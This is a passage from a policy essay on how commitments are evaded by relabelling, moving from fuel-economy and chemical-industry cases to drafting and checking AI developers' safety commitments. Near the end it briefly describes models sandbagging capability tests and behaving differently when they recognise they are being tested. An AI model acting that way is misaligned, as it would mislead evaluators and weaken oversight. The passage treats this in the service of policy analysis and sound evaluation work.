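Regulators tried two repairs, the first of which was to narrow the definition of a light truck. According to *Fuel Economy Standards for New Light Trucks*, a flat cargo floor now qualified a vehicle as a light truck only if it had at least three rows of seats, which ruled out the PT Cruiser. From the 2011 model year, most smaller SUVs with two-wheel drive were also reclassified as cars. The Department of Energy put the number affected that year at nearly 1.1 million vehicles, or 9.4% of sales.

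The second repair, in NHTSA's *Average Fuel Economy Standards for Light Trucks Model Years 2008-2011* (2006), tied each vehicle's target to its footprint, roughly the area between its four wheels. Larger vehicles get easier targets. NHTSA later applied the same method to cars. A manufacturer can no longer offset a large pickup simply by selling more small ones, so it has to improve vehicles of every size.

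Neither repair removed the boundary between cars and trucks. An SUV with four-wheel drive and enough ground clearance can still count as a truck while the two-wheel-drive version of the same model counts as a car. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *What Makes a Car a Truck and Why it Matters* criticized the remaining gap for letting crossovers, which are SUVs built like cars, qualify as trucks. Trucks made up more than 60% of new vehicles by the early 2020s. The size-based targets also gave manufacturers a new incentive to make vehicles bigger, because bigger vehicles get easier targets.

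Still, average fuel economy rose considerably after the mid-2000s, as regulators raised the standards for both cars and light trucks. Tightening the standards for both categories can achieve more than fixing a badly drawn line between them.

### Responsible Care

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main trade body of the US chemical industry, launched Responsible Care in 1989. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people five years earlier, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry had fallen from 30% to 14% over the decade. Every member had to adopt the programme, which contained more than 100 management practices.

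King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) explains that the codes set out what members had to do but not what they had to achieve. For example, a company had to work towards "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", but it chose how much to reduce and how. King and Lenox note that using less office paper could have been enough. Members assessed their own progress once a year. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

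King and Lenox tested whether members polluted less. US law required factories to report their toxic emissions whether or not they belonged to the programme, so King and Lenox could follow 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of a very dangerous substance could count 5,000 times as much as a pound of a mild one. They then calculated how much pollution to expect from each facility, given its size and branch of the industry, and compared this with what it had reported.

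Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. Members also improved more slowly than non-members after the programme began. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but non-members began cutting theirs faster after 1990, while members continued at about their earlier pace.

This does not prove that joining made companies worse. When King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, partly because few companies joined or left during those years. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier, or improved in ways the study did not measure, such as having fewer accidents. King and Lenox were more confident that the programme had brought no improvement than that it had done harm.

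They suggested that companies could use membership as a "smoke screen", since outsiders would find it harder to tell good companies from bad ones when all had signed the same code. They contrasted this with the nuclear power industry's own safety institute, which had twice shared its findings on particular operators with the government regulator, leading to a shutdown order in one case.

The association's successor later replaced the codes with a standard management system and required members to have outside auditors certify it. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry was already citing the new system and outside checks on plant security. According to King's account in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, a federal report said the research had directly helped to improve the programme. Basta, writing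 in the trade press, called the shift towards mandatory compliance and auditing "remarkable".

It is less clear that the repair reduced pollution. To certify a management system, an auditor checks whether a company has goals, procedures and records, and a company can have all of these and still emit as much as before. Certification makes it much harder to sign the code and then do nothing, but it does not fix the original weakness, which was that members chose their own targets.

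### What carries over to AI

The whaling test applies best to AI. A court or regulator can ask whether a developer's conduct is reasonable for its claimed purpose, without having to prove what the developer intended. If a company opens a "research preview" to millions of people, for instance, the court or regulator can ask what the company wanted to learn, why it needed so many users, and what it did with the findings.

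Food advertising also shows that a small percentage can hide a large number when the audience is very large, as it is for AI products. A developer might say that only 0.01% of conversations with its model involve a serious attempt to get help with a crime. At a billion conversations a day, that would be 100,000 attempts.

Responsible Care is probably the closest match to today's safety frameworks, because in both, companies write their own targets and mostly judge their own progress. Its membership shows that signing a commitment is not evidence that a company is careful. The chemical companies with the most to gain from a better reputation joined most readily, and they included many of the heaviest polluters. A similar pattern would be harder to detect among AI companies. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members only because the law required both to report the same figures,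 and no comparable record exists for the dangers of AI models.

Even if the law required inspections, an AI model's abilities would be harder to measure than most of what is regulated in the other cases. Two honest inspectors who count dead whales or measure a car's ground clearance will get nearly the same answer. A model's abilities have to be inferred from tests, and the results depend on which tools the model has, how skilfully the testers prompt it and how much computation they let it use. A high score can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but a low score may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. A developer can therefore get a low risk rating by testing less thoroughly, without falsifying anything.

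Some of what matters in AI commitments is as easy to check as a count of whales: how many people have access to a model, when they got access, the date of the safety report, and whether anyone can download the weights. The disputes over Gemini 2.5 Pro were mostly about facts of this kind, and outsiders could follow them much more easily than the argument over whether OpenAI's models had reached the "Critical" level.

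The older cases also moved slowly. The court ruled about 26 years after Japan's first research hunt, and King and Lenox needed ten years of data. An AI developer may release several generations of models in two years, so a ruling on one model's safeguards could come long after the company has retired that model. The ruling would still help with later models if the judges set a general test, as they did for whaling.

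Finally, fuel economy is an average, so a loophole that exempts a tenth of vehicles wastes a limited amount of fuel. After noticing the PT Cruiser, regulators could wait a few years to close the gap without much harm. Waiting is more dangerous with the most serious AI risks, because a single model that escapes a commitment could do most of the damage the commitment was meant to prevent.

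## Drafting commitments that survive relabelling

Most repairs to the older promises began with new wording. Lawyers have long argued about which wording is hardest to get around, usually by comparing rules with standards. A rule sets out in advance what the developer must do, such as "Publish the report by the day of release." Under a standard such as "Publish the report in good time", somebody has to decide afterwards whether, say, three weeks was soon enough.

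### Rules, standards and creative compliance

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) treats the choice between the two largely as a question of cost. A rule takes more work to write, since lawmakers have to settle the details before anyone acts. A standard takes less work to write but more each time it applies, because people pay for advice about what it means and a court has to work out the answer. Rules are therefore better for common situations and standards for rare or varied ones. If a rule takes 300 hours longer to write than a standard, but each case under the standard takes 40 hours longer to settle, the rule saves time overall by the eighth case. AI companies release models many times a year, so the deadline for a safety report should probably be a rule. Escapes from a test environment are rarer and more varied, so a standard such as "adequate containment" makes more sense for them.

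Kaplow also distinguished precision from simplicity. The 35% audience threshold in the food advertising pledge missed most of the advertisements children saw, partly because it was so simple. Adding a count of child viewers would have made it fit its purpose better, and it would still have been a rule.

This calculation leaves out people who study a rule to get around it. In *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem*, McBarnet (2001) called this "creative compliance", which means obeying the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. When Britain proposed a sales tax on heating fuel, some university residences sold their boilers to a separate company but kept them in the basement. The company reclaimed the tax on the fuel and sold the residences hot water, which was untaxed. In another case, employers avoided social insurance contributions by paying bonuses in shares. When the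 government extended the contributions to anything traded on a recognised exchange, the employers paid bonuses in fine wine instead.

Broad wording has also failed. In the 1980s, British companies used "orphan subsidiaries" to keep debts out of their accounts. A parent company had to include a subsidiary in its accounts if the parent owned more than half the share capital or controlled who sat on the board. It could avoid both tests by splitting the shares and board seats equally with a bank and giving its own directors two votes for each of the bank's. Parliament then added a broader test of whether the parent actually exercised control. Companies responded by forming joint ventures with an equal partner and claiming that neither was in control.

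Regulators were also reluctant to use their broad powers. Officials worried about losing in court, and one told researchers that "a daft judge can kill a standard". A British accounting standard that required companies to report the substance of their transactions took nine years and four drafts to write. By 2001, according to McBarnet, the enforcement panel had used it only once, against a small company.

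McBarnet concluded that wording alone would not stop creative compliance unless companies and their advisers changed their attitude to the law. That seems right, but better wording can still make evasion harder. A company kept full control of an orphan subsidiary, but had to bring in an equal partner to use a joint venture.

In *Making tax law more certain*, John Braithwaite, an Australian scholar of regulation, proposed combining general principles with detailed rules. A few principles bind the taxpayer, and the rules serve as worked examples of how the principles apply. If a rule and a principle conflict, the principle takes precedence. An AI commitment could state the principle that the public should be able to read about a model's dangers before outsiders start using it, and list previews and limited access as examples. The principle would still bind a developer that called its release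 an "early-access edition", even though that label isn't on the list.

The best evidence that such principles can be applied consistently comes from nursing homes. Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995), in *The Politics of Legalism*, studied Australian inspectors who applied 31 broad standards, including one that staff respect residents' dignity. In 50 homes, an independent rater visited at the same time as the official team and scored the home separately. The correlation between their total scores was 0.93. Before comparing notes, they gave the same rating 88% of the time even on whether a home was "homelike".

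By 1986, American nursing-home inspectors had over 500 federal standards to check, and most also had to check state ones. In one study, state and federal teams visited the same 20 homes about a month apart, and only 8% of the faults that either team recorded were recorded by both. In a better-designed study, with both teams present at once, agreement was still only 58%. Braithwaite and Braithwaite watched inspectors in the United States and Australia and concluded that the long list of standards gave the Americans more discretion. Inspectors couldn't check everything, so they looked for problems that seemed serious and then searched for a regulation to record them under.

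The Australian result may not transfer easily to AI. Industry, unions and residents' groups had negotiated the standards together, and 93% of the homes' nursing directors had attended a course on them. AI developers and their critics have much less common ground. Julia Black, a scholar of regulation, argued in *Forms and paradoxes of principles-based regulation* (2008) that regulating by principles can help build trust but needs some trust to exist already. She added that detailed rules have many of the same problems.

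Tax specialists have also disagreed about drafting law as principles. Pinder, in *The coherent principles approach to tax law design*, argued for the Australian Treasury's view that principles could make tax law more certain and more flexible. *Improving (not perfecting) tax legislation* is more cautious about the British experience and recommends principles only in appropriate cases. AI safety commitments should probably combine a short binding principle with precise rules for dates, access and tests, where outsiders can check the facts.

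### Coverage by purpose, similarity and substance

Lawmakers in other fields have tried to cover things that people will rename or redesign. The Chemical Weapons Convention uses a "general-purpose criterion" to do this. NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide from India's authority for the treaty, explains that all toxic chemicals and their precursors are chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The types and quantities must also be consistent with those purposes. A factory may keep tonnes of chlorine to purify water, but a government that puts the same chlorine into bombs has made a chemical weapon.

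The convention also lists specific chemicals, but governments use the lists mainly to decide what to declare and inspect, and the ban doesn't depend on them. In 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent that was not on any list, but it still counted as a chemical weapon without an amendment to the treaty. Chlorine wasn't listed either, but that gave Syria no defence after inspectors concluded that its air force had dropped the gas on several towns. The definition covered both cases, although it did not prevent the attacks.

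Most disputes have concerned the permitted purposes, which include law enforcement. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre where gunmen were holding hostages, and more than 120 hostages died. The treaty's members did not declare until 2021 that spraying such drugs was inconsistent with law enforcement. There has been a related argument over tear gas, because the treaty text published by METI, Japan's economy ministry, separately bans riot control agents "as a method of warfare", which could suggest that no other limit applies to them. Chayes, Meselson and Smith replied in *Proposed Guidelines on the Status of Riot Control Agents* that every such agent is also a toxic chemical under the treaty's definitions, so its type and quantity must suit a permitted purpose. On their reading, a government could not justify stockpiling tear gas in artillery shells by classifying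 it as police equipment.

Drug laws use similarity instead of purpose. The US Federal Analogue Act of 1986 covers a substance whose chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a banned drug and which has, or is supposed to have, a similar effect. A chemist can no longer evade the law just by moving one atom, but the similarity test is vague. In 1992 a federal judge in Colorado found the act too vague to apply to the stimulant AET, after chemists had disagreed about whether its structure was similar enough. The Supreme Court later required prosecutors to prove that a seller knew the substance was controlled, or knew the features that made it an analogue.

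The act also applies only to substances intended for human consumption, so sellers packaged them as "bath salts" and printed "not for human consumption" on the label. Juries could disregard the label, but each case required a trial. Britain went further in 2016 and banned the supply of almost all psychoactive substances, with a short list of exemptions such as alcohol, caffeine and medicines. A government review two years later found that shops had largely stopped selling the new drugs, although street dealers had taken over much of the trade. Defence lawyers relied on the exemptions, and at least one trial collapsed because laughing gas arguably counted as a medicine. The Court of Appeal later rejected that argument.

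American courts look at what a transaction achieved besides saving tax. In 1935 the Supreme Court ruled against Evelyn Gregory, who had created a company, passed shares through it and dissolved it within days. She had followed every step in the statute for a tax-free reorganisation, but the court held that no real reorganisation had taken place. Since 2010, a statute has required courts applying this doctrine to ask whether the transaction meaningfully changed the taxpayer's economic position and whether the taxpayer had a substantial purpose besides saving federal income tax. The penalty for failing this test is 20% of the unpaid tax, or 40% if the taxpayer did not disclose the relevant facts.

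This test has loopholes too. A similar British ruling went against a scheme that had no business purpose and in which every step was "all over by lunch". McBarnet found that advisers afterwards spread their schemes over a longer time and took care to record a business purpose in the minutes. *Responsive Regulation, Tax Compliance, and Tax Avoidance* describes anti-abuse rules as notoriously difficult to apply but arguably essential to public trust in a tax system. The same might be true of a rule that counts an AI "preview" as a release if people use it like one.

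### Seven practices for AI texts

These devices, together with the disputes over AI commitments, suggest seven drafting practices.

| Practice | Move that it makes harder |
|---|---|
| Define triggers by who can use the model | Calling a release a "preview" or "experiment" |
| Presume that a model is covered unless the developer shows that an exemption applies | Leaving a doubtful model untested |
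| Keep a closed list of exemptions, each with an expiry date | Inventing an exception when a model needs one |
| Publish a notice whenever an exemption is used | Relying on an exception nobody knows about |
| Name a test for each threshold in advance | Choosing the test after seeing the scores |
| Follow the stricter reading until the ambiguity is resolved | Benefiting from one's own unclear wording |
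| Date and publish every interpretation | Changing what a text means without changing the text |

Presumed coverage is the most contentious of these. Bruce (2023) argued in *The Burden of Proof in Taxation Disputes* that making Australian taxpayers disprove an accusation of tax avoidance conflicts with the rule of law, and that the tax authority should have to produce evidence for its opinion. The objection has force where someone faces a penalty, but it is weaker where a developer only has to run a test or write a report, since the developer holds nearly all the evidence about its own model. A law could reasonably presume coverage for those duties and still require a regulator to prove a breach before imposing a fine.

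Following the stricter reading has a precedent in contract law, where courts often interpret unclear wording against the party that drafted it. An insurer, for example, can lose a dispute because it worded an exclusion ambiguously. An AI company that writes its own safety framework is in much the same position, except that the public hasn't signed a contract and usually can't sue.

### Rewriting the promise to publish safety results

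In July 2023 the companies that signed the White House commitments promised reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope". That wording leaves at least three terms open to argument ("new", "significant" and "public") and sets no deadline. A stricter version might read:

> The developer will publish a safety report on each model by the time anyone outside its staff can use it, directly or through another product, whatever the developer calls the model or the stage of access. The report will give results for every test of dangerous abilities in the public annex, list any other annex tests that are unfinished, name the outside testers and state when they had access. If a model scores no higher on any of the dangerous-ability tests than a model on which the developer has already published a full report, the developer need only publish the test results. The only exemptions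 are: (a) access for up to 60 days for up to 200 people who pay nothing and use the model only to evaluate it; (b) security repairs that leave the annex results unchanged within the margin of error; and (c) details that would help someone cause serious harm, if the developer states what kind of detail it has left out. The developer will publish a notice on the day it uses an exemption. Each exemption expires after two years unless the developer publicly renews it and gives reasons.

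Under the old wording, Google could call Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental" and publish its model card 22 days after opening the model to everyone, without clearly missing a deadline. The new wording would have made the report due on 25 March 2025, the first day of public access. The exemption for evaluators would not have applied, because anyone could use the model. Google would also have had to name its outside testers and give their dates of access.

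The rewritten clause would not have stopped Google from collecting early feedback. Google could have given the model to 200 evaluators in March, published a notice and opened the model to the public when the report was ready. If the company had finished its dangerous-capability tests before release, it could also have published those results on 25 March and added the rest later. At worst, the public would have waited about three weeks for a free model.

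The same clause would have required OpenAI to publish at least test results for GPT-4.1, even though more capable models existed. Paragraph 3 resembles an exemption in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which reduces some duties for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one the developer has already assessed. Unlike that exemption, paragraph 3 requires new test results, because a less capable model can still have weaker protections.

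### Rewriting the rule on high cyber capability

The disputed line in OpenAI's 2025 framework requires misalignment safeguards for "large-scale internal deployment" of a model rated High in cybersecurity. It doesn't define "large-scale", and the February dispute was about whether the requirement also depends on long-range autonomy. The threshold in the same row is also open to argument, because it depends on whether targets are "reasonably hardened" or flaws "operationally relevant". A rewritten version might read:

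> 1. Before running a covered model for more than 1,000 hours a week, the developer will put in place misalignment safeguards that meet the High standard. Hours are added up across all copies of the model, leaving out only work done solely to evaluate it.
> 2. A model is covered unless the developer has shown that it solves fewer than half of the hacking tasks in Annex A, each of which takes a median human expert eight hours.
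> 3. A covered model is exempt if the developer has shown that it completes fewer than one in ten of the long tasks in Annex B without human direction.
> 4. "Shown" means established with 95% confidence, using the best tools and settings available to the developer, on tests named publicly before training began. The developer will publish the results before relying on them.
> 5. If any wording is unclear, the developer will follow the stricter reading until it publishes a dated interpretation. The interpretation will apply only to models whose training begins after it is published.

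The eight-hour test comes from METR's example framework, which sets a threshold at 50% reliability on such tasks. METR offers it as an illustration, and it may not match the level of danger OpenAI had in mind for "High". The other numbers are also placeholders, meant to let both sides calculate the same answer.

Requiring the developer to show a low score removes one reason to test too little. If a model can complete a share *p* of the tasks, and the tasks are independent, its chance of failing *n* in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model that could complete one in ten would still fail ten in a row about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), so ten failures are only weak evidence that a model is below that level. The chance drops below 5% only at 29 straight failures. For the hacking test, where the limit is one half, five straight failures are enough, so a developer could clear a simple translation model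 quickly.

GPT-5.3-Codex would have been covered, because OpenAI could not rule out that it had reached High. OpenAI also admitted that it lacked robust tests for long-range autonomy, so it could not have shown that the model was exempt. The safeguards would have had to be ready before staff used the model above the 1,000-hour limit. OpenAI's existing monitoring would not have been enough, so it would have had to improve that monitoring, restrict staff use or build a proper test of autonomy. It could not have applied a new interpretation to a model it had already trained.

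The rewritten clause adopts the stricter position in the February dispute. A company that preferred the other policy could state just as clearly that the safeguards apply only to models with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy. Had OpenAI done so, critics would have disputed the policy when it published the framework in April 2025, rather than ten months later, when the model was already in use.

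### What still gets through

Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, hires a clever lawyer to avoid both new clauses.

| Larkfield's move | Result |
|---|---|
| It opens a model to everyone as a "community experiment" | Fails, because outsiders can use the model |
| It puts the model inside a partner's app | Fails, because use through another product counts |
| It lets 40 staff run 10,000 copies at once | Fails after six minutes, when the copies reach 1,000 hours |
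| It has 5,000 programmers "evaluate" the model by writing the company's software | Fails, because the work is not solely evaluation |
| It sells work done by the model but gives nobody access | Avoids the publication clause |
| It has a half-owned company train and release the model | Probably avoids both clauses |
| It picks unusually difficult tasks for the annexes | May avoid the cyber safeguards |
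| It uses weak safeguards and declares them adequate | Avoids the purpose of the cyber clause |
| It amends the text before training the next model | Succeeds, but in public |

The trigger does not cover sales of finished work, so a company could use an unreleased model to write software or design drugs for customers as long as its own staff typed every instruction. Extending the trigger to anyone who receives the model's output would close this gap, but it would also cover everyone who reads a press release the model drafted. The cyber clause still applies to work sold this way, because it counts the model's running time regardless of where the customer is.

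The half-owned company is a variant of the orphan subsidiary. A drafter could extend "developer" to any company that supplies most of the computing power or owns a large share of the model. Larkfield's lawyer would then look for an arrangement just below either threshold. A principle that covers anyone who substantially directs the training would be harder to avoid, but somebody would have to decide what "substantially" means.

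The annexes create a less obvious problem: under the cyber clause, a low score frees the developer from a duty, so it gains from choosing hard tasks. The eight-hour limit restricts this, but Larkfield could still choose experts who work unusually fast or tasks that depend on obscure software. An outside body could choose the tasks instead. Larkfield might also use poor methods to draw out the model's abilities, and a requirement to use "the best tools and settings available" would not help much if it had never looked for better ones.

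A model might even underperform on purpose. OpenAI calls this "sandbagging" and lists it among the risks it is still researching. It suggests finding a testing method that overcomes the problem or using a conservative upper estimate of what the model can do. Under the rewritten clause, a developer with evidence of sandbagging would surely not have "shown" a low ability, but one without such evidence could still claim the exemption in good faith and be wrong.

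### Delays, needless work and old tests

If coverage is presumed, developers will write some reports nobody needs. The short report for weaker models limits this extra work, and so would quick checks before full assessments. METR's example framework includes light, possibly automated tests at each doubling of "effective compute", a measure that also reflects gains in efficiency. A hundredfold increase would include six doublings, and automated tests at those points should take far less work than six full assessments. The framework also includes light tests before new teams or new tools get access to the model, and a full assessment before it goes on the market.

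Strict readings can produce silly results. Under the publication clause, a visitor who tries an unfinished model at Larkfield's office counts as "anyone outside its own staff". The evaluation exemption would cover the visit only if the visitor was really evaluating the model. A sensible interpretation would also exempt a brief supervised demonstration. The rule against applying interpretations to existing models would then look needlessly rigid, and a drafter might allow exceptions approved by an independent body.

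Delays can also harm safety, because a new model may be better at finding security flaws, and defenders who get it three weeks late have three fewer weeks to fix them. The 200-person exemption helps only a few defenders, and only those using the model to evaluate it. A separate exemption for critical repairs might be justified if it is temporary and notice is given on the day it begins. Without an expiry date, it could easily become a permanent early-release programme.

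Fixed tests go out of date quickly. OpenAI's Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, so that test can no longer distinguish Astra from a stronger model. Under the rewritten cyber clause, a test that has become too easy errs on the side of caution, because more and more models score too high to qualify for an exemption. But an old test can also miss a new kind of attack, and then a dangerous model may get a low score. The developer could announce a replacement before training its next model and use both tests for a year, with the stricter result deciding whether the clause covers a model. That would make it harder to replace a test just because it had given an unwelcome result.

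### How strict a text can be before companies refuse to sign

*Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) warns against judging an agreement by how well its members comply. It imagines a school board member who cuts rehearsals and finds that the orchestras still make few mistakes. She concludes that rehearsals are unnecessary, but the orchestras may have chosen easier music. Governments likewise tend to sign treaties they can easily keep. The paper defines a treaty's "depth" as how far its members must depart from what they would have done without it.

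High compliance with an undemanding agreement is weak evidence that governments would keep a more demanding one. The SALT II arms treaty, for example, limited missile launchers but allowed the superpowers' nuclear weapons to increase by 50% to 70%. Similarly, most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before governments ratified the Montreal Protocol.

Downs and colleagues used a model of two countries that cut tariffs to explain why deeper promises need more enforcement. Each country benefits if both cut, but does even better for a while by cheating. The other country can respond by raising its own tariffs for *T* periods. If *G* is the one-time gain from cheating, *B* the benefit of cooperation that the cheater then loses in each period, and *δ* the weight it gives to each later period, cheating does not pay as long as

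*G* ≤ *B*(*δ* + *δ*² + … + *δ*ᵀ).

As the promised cut gets larger, *G* grows faster than *B*, so the punishment has to last longer. In the example with *δ* = 0.95, two periods of punishment were enough to support a 5% cut, but even permanent punishment could not support a cut of more than about 37%.

An AI developer that skips a promised six-week test may gain a lead over competitors and may face only a few days of bad press. A penalty that weak can probably sustain only promises that require little of developers. The Paris Call's shutdown mechanism may be an example, since most developers would want one anyway. Tightening a definition makes a promise more demanding even if its headline stays the same, so companies have reason to resist wording that drafters present as mere clarification.

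Downs and colleagues acknowledged that some arms treaties at the end of the Cold War were exceptions. These required large cuts without much enforcement, although the collapse of the Soviet system makes it hard to know what would have happened without the treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention is another partial exception. It has a very broad definition and inspections, yet it has 193 parties, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025). But most of those countries had no chemical weapons to give up, so the treaty required deep changes from only a few.

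Later evidence suggests that some kinds of strictness reduce treaty membership more than others. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, examined more than 200 global environmental treaties. Treaties with more specific obligations had fewer members, but monitoring and enforcement provisions made no significant difference. Dispute settlement procedures and help with compliance both increased membership. The study could not include treaties that governments never agreed on, so it may understate how much ambitious terms reduce membership. Its findings also may not fully apply to companies, which face competitors and investors in ways that countries do not.

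If the pattern holds for AI, precise definitions are likely to deter some developers from signing, but compliance checks may not. Drafters could offset this by offering signatories benefits such as free access to a government testing institute or quick rulings on unclear clauses. Small developers would probably value these benefits most, since they have fewer staff to run tests.

A strict text can also cover more worrying releases than a loose one, even if fewer developers sign it. In the earlier invented example, a loose text signed by 90% of developers covered only 37% of all worrying releases. If tighter drafting made each of the four conditions keep 95% of the worrying cases, the text would cover about 81% of its signatories' worrying releases. It would then cover more of the total than the loose text if more than about 45% of developers signed. This assumes that all developers make equally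 many worrying releases. In practice, a handful of companies build the most capable models, so a text that lost half the industry but kept those companies might do very well, while one that lost only the leading developer might miss the most important model.

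## Checking compliance from outside

Even a strictly worded commitment does little if outsiders can't tell whether the company keeps it. Some outsiders read only what the company publishes, while others spend months working in its offices. Those with more access can usually prove more, but they depend more on the company, which decides whether to let them in and may want a say in what they publish.

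### Scoring public evidence

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the first comprehensive check of the 2023 commitments. It splits the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. It scores the 15 companies that signed in 2023 and Apple, which joined in 2024. It counts only evidence that the companies had published by the end of 2024.

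The average score was 54%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of them scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but with 11 zeros and no perfect scores it cannot be above 21%.)

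A zero means the scorers found no adequate public evidence, not that a company had left its weights unguarded. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish this kind of information, and a detailed account of a company's security could help a thief. The 17% is therefore weak evidence about how well companies protected their weights, but good evidence that the public could not check. Companies could probably have disclosed more without much risk, since at least one met each of the three indicators on weight security.

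The scorers also had to decide what vague words meant. The companies had promised to protect children, for example, without specifying how. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for working with two child-protection organisations, although they noted that encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal, so a stricter team would have produced lower scores. Two members of the team separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, compared with roughly half if they had given out points at random at about the same overall rate. The remaining results, about a quarter, depended on a discussion afterwards.

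Companies scored highest on marking AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92%, partly because companies that made no sound or image models passed automatically. Awarding a pass when a promise doesn't apply is fair to a company that really makes no such models, but it can also reward one that has relabelled something to avoid the promise. Wang and colleagues prevented one form of this problem by choosing each company's flagship model themselves, so no company could avoid scrutiny by calling its best model experimental. But they looked at only one model per company, so they would miss a second model released without a report, as GPT-4.1 was.

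The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies against its reviewers' view of good practice, not against what each company promised. For the summer 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence on nine companies across 37 indicators until 3 June. Five of the companies also answered its survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, including risk assessment and governance, and the institute averaged their grades.

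Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers found that almost no company had obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. Only OpenAI disclosed how its outside testing related to use by its own staff, and it acknowledged that testers had finished only "after some period of broad internal use".

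These reviewers judge what a policy contains, so they can mark down a company for an empty policy even if the company follows it faithfully. They also noticed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened earlier pledges to pause development. Comparing a company's conduct with only its latest policy would not reveal that change.

But a low grade doesn't show that a company broke a promise, and the grades depend on who gives them. Each reviewer decided how to weigh the indicators, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, which measures agreement with a political demand more than the quality of the company's safety work. The institute also has to take companies' official reports on trust. It left out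 how well companies protect their model weights because they disclose so little about it, whereas Wang and colleagues gave zeros for the same lack of disclosure.

### Tracking policies over time

A yearly score can miss a rule change made shortly before the company would have broken the rule. The Midas Project, the watchdog that complained about GPT-5.3-Codex, runs a dashboard called Watchtower, which records changes to AI companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them. A group doing this work keeps dated copies of each policy, compares every new version with the last, and checks which version was in force when a model came out. The case against xAI's coding model needed only two public documents, the framework that set the limit on lying and the model's test results.

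Trackers can prove the order of events, so they are good at catching unannounced changes to a commitment's wording. They have more trouble when a company reads the same words differently, or when the important conduct happens inside the company. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, the Midas Project had a strong case largely because OpenAI had explained its reading, and admitted the limits of its internal monitoring, in a public system card. A company that had disclosed less would have been harder to accuse. Tracking can therefore put more open companies at a disadvantage, unless all companies have to publish some minimum of information.

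Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, concludes that safety commitments "seem to give way" when they conflict with releasing a model. Her cases show that this happens, but not how often, because a list of failures leaves out the promises that companies kept. Ten failures would be much more damning in 20 difficult releases than in 1,000.

Campaigners also choose which cases to pursue, and they get more attention for finding a violation than for clearing a company. They don't have to hear the company's side first. Still, their evidence is public, so anyone can check and dispute their argument. Campaigners seem well suited to bringing complaints, but someone else should decide them.

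### Testing by governments and independent evaluators

Outside testers can examine what a model does, which can't be learned from documents alone. If they get a model to carry out a dangerous attack, that proves it has the ability, whatever the developer calls the model or its release. But the developer chooses which models to hand over, so testers may never see a model it describes as a minor update. Testers who see only the model also learn very little about whether the developer followed its own procedures.

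Governments mostly depend on the same cooperation. Newsday (2026) reported that an executive order signed in June lets the US government vet the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees. The administration did not publish the framework for these reviews, and in September ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to publish it. Until he does, outsiders cannot know which models should go through a review or what the government does when it finds a problem.

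Britain has had difficulty getting access to new models at all. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British institute. Two weeks later, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, covered reports that the UK's AI Security Institute would not get to test either company's new models. Such a refusal doesn't clearly break the Seoul commitments, which only require companies to explain how governments take part in testing, "if at all".

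Until recently, outside testers also often saw only the finished model, shortly before its public release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Testing at that stage could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for signs that they are working against their developers, adds that many risks depend on the developer's monitoring and procedures as well as on the model. A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

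In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies proposed "embedded" evaluators, who would work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun to receive such access and would publish its results. Embedded evaluators could catch many cases where a company avoids a commitment by relabeling what it does, because they can see, for example, when staff are using a model that the company has not yet called deployed.

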